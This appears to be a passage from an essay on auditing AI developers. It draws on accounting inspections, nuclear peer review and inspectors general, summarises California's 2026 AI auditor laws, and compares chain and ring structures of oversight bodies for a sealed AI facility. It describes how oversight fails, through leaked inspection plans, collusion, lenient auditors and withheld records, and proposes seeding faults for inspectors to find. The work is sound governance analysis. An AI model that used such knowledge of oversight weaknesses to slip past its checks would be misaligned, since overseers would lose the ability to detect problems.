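In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and re-examine some of their audits. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members. In 2023 the inspectors found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The figure was 39% in 2024. For the four largest US firms, it was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

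After two decades of inspections, auditors were still often signing opinions they could not fully support. The average audit is probably better than the ones inspected, because inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, and a flawed audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The inspectors do at least find faults, which the firms rarely did when they reviewed each other.

The board's inspection plans have also leaked. KPMG, another of the large firms, hired former members of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then reviewed some of those audits before the inspectors did. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the case. A facility's auditors should therefore keep their list of seeded faults secret from anyone who might soon work for the manager.

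### Operators who inspect each other

American nuclear operators have made mutual inspection work better than the accountants did. After the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other companies to inspect each plant, then grades the plant on the findings. The institute does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The operators have a strong reason to be strict because a serious accident at one plant could lead the government to close them all.

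The institute still needed the regulator's help at Peach Bottom, the plant where operators slept on duty. It had criticised the plant for years, but Philadelphia Electric had not fixed the problems. In January 1988, ten months after the regulator shut the plant down, the institute's president sent a scathing letter to the company, whose two most senior executives soon left. The institute had much more influence once the plant was losing money.

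AI companies share the operators' fear that one company's disaster will hurt them all. But electricity companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer from another state could inspect a plant without competing for its customers. An OpenAI inspector who saw Anthropic's training runs would learn things worth billions of dollars. Peer inspection would be easier among the outside evaluators, who have fewer secrets of their own, though they would need the companies' permission to show each other confidential records.

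US inspectors general also check one another. Their offices review each other's audits about every three years, and a committee made up mostly of inspectors general looks into complaints against individual ones. The committee can report misconduct but cannot dismiss anyone. The President can, and these checks did not stop President Trump from dismissing about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

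### California's rules for AI auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on who may check AI companies. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator who tests a model for another purpose could apparently work unregistered.

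AB 1405 sets rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although the company it audits may pay it a reasonable fee.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
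- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted text lets them seek one as soon as the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes to be hired still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

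The auditor's report must describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. This rule is valuable in a sealed facility, where a manager might otherwise withhold records without any reader finding out. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. The auditor must keep its evidence for at least ten years.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, and an auditor may not punish its own staff for doing so. The state may investigate a complaint and remove the auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. But the law does not require anyone to inspect audits routinely, the way the accounting board does. A careless auditor whose client is happy with its work may never attract a complaint.

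The other law, SB 813, creates a more select group called independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the state until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can earn and lose this status. In setting the criteria, the state must consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from company control. A company may pay one of these organisations at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the results. In setting the procedures for suspending one, the state must consider misleading statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

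SB 813 does not require any AI company to hire a verifier, and a California Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary. An earlier version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given companies a much stronger incentive to hire one by protecting them from civil claims over harm caused by certified AI. That protection would also have given them good reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

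Both laws mainly prepare for audits that other laws may require. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues for a permanent body that keeps revising the standards for AI audits. It argues that fixed standards go out of date too quickly, internal audits easily become "safety-washing", and standards written by the industry lack credibility. The case for revision is strong, since a test plan from 2024 would have paid little attention to agents that pass messages to one another. But accountants had detailed standards long before Enron, and those standards didn't prevent the fraud. The board, or someone else, would also have to check whether auditors followed its standards.

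### A chain or a ring

Oversight bodies can form a chain, in which each checks the one below, or a ring, in which they check each other and there is no final checker. Hurwicz mentions that Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues emphasise this kind of mutual enforcement and reject Thomas Hobbes's view that a group needs an outside sovereign to enforce its rules.

Suppose three bodies oversee a facility, and each has a 20% chance of being slack in a given year, independently of the others. A careful body notices if the one it checks is slack. In a chain, where no one checks the top body, slackness goes unnoticed if the top body is slack or if the lower two both are. At least one slack body goes unnoticed in about 23% of years. In a ring, where the bottom body checks the top one, this happens only if at least two of the three are slack, which is about 10% of years. The ring loses much of this advantage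 if the three tend to be slack at the same time.

| Threat | How a chain breaks | How a ring breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Nobody notices if the top body stops looking | A body and its checker both stop looking |
| Collusion | The top body makes a deal with the one below | All the members agree to go easy on each other |
| Inaction | The top body hears of a problem and does nothing | Members report a problem, but none can order another to fix it |
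| Political pressure | Whoever appoints the top body replaces it | Whoever funds or appoints the members removes several at once |

A ring of two is the weakest, because the two bodies can trade good reports. With three or more, each body can check one that does not check it in return, so a deal has to include everyone. Large accounting firms show that such a deal can still happen when all the members benefit from leniency, so the members should have different interests. At a sealed facility, they might be a government inspectorate, a non-profit evaluator and a group of specialists working for the insurers, each planting faults for the next to find.

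The ring would also need someone outside it who could act on its findings, such as a congressional committee with cleared members. The committee would need evidence that people without AI expertise could understand. Each body in the ring could report how many seeded faults it found. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest another measure, the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them. They consider it more informative than the number of times anyone stopped the work, since a good challenge can make a stop unnecessary. If a reviewer challenged 40 decisions and none changed, she might have been wrong every time, or the manager might have been ignoring her. The committee could question both of them to find out.
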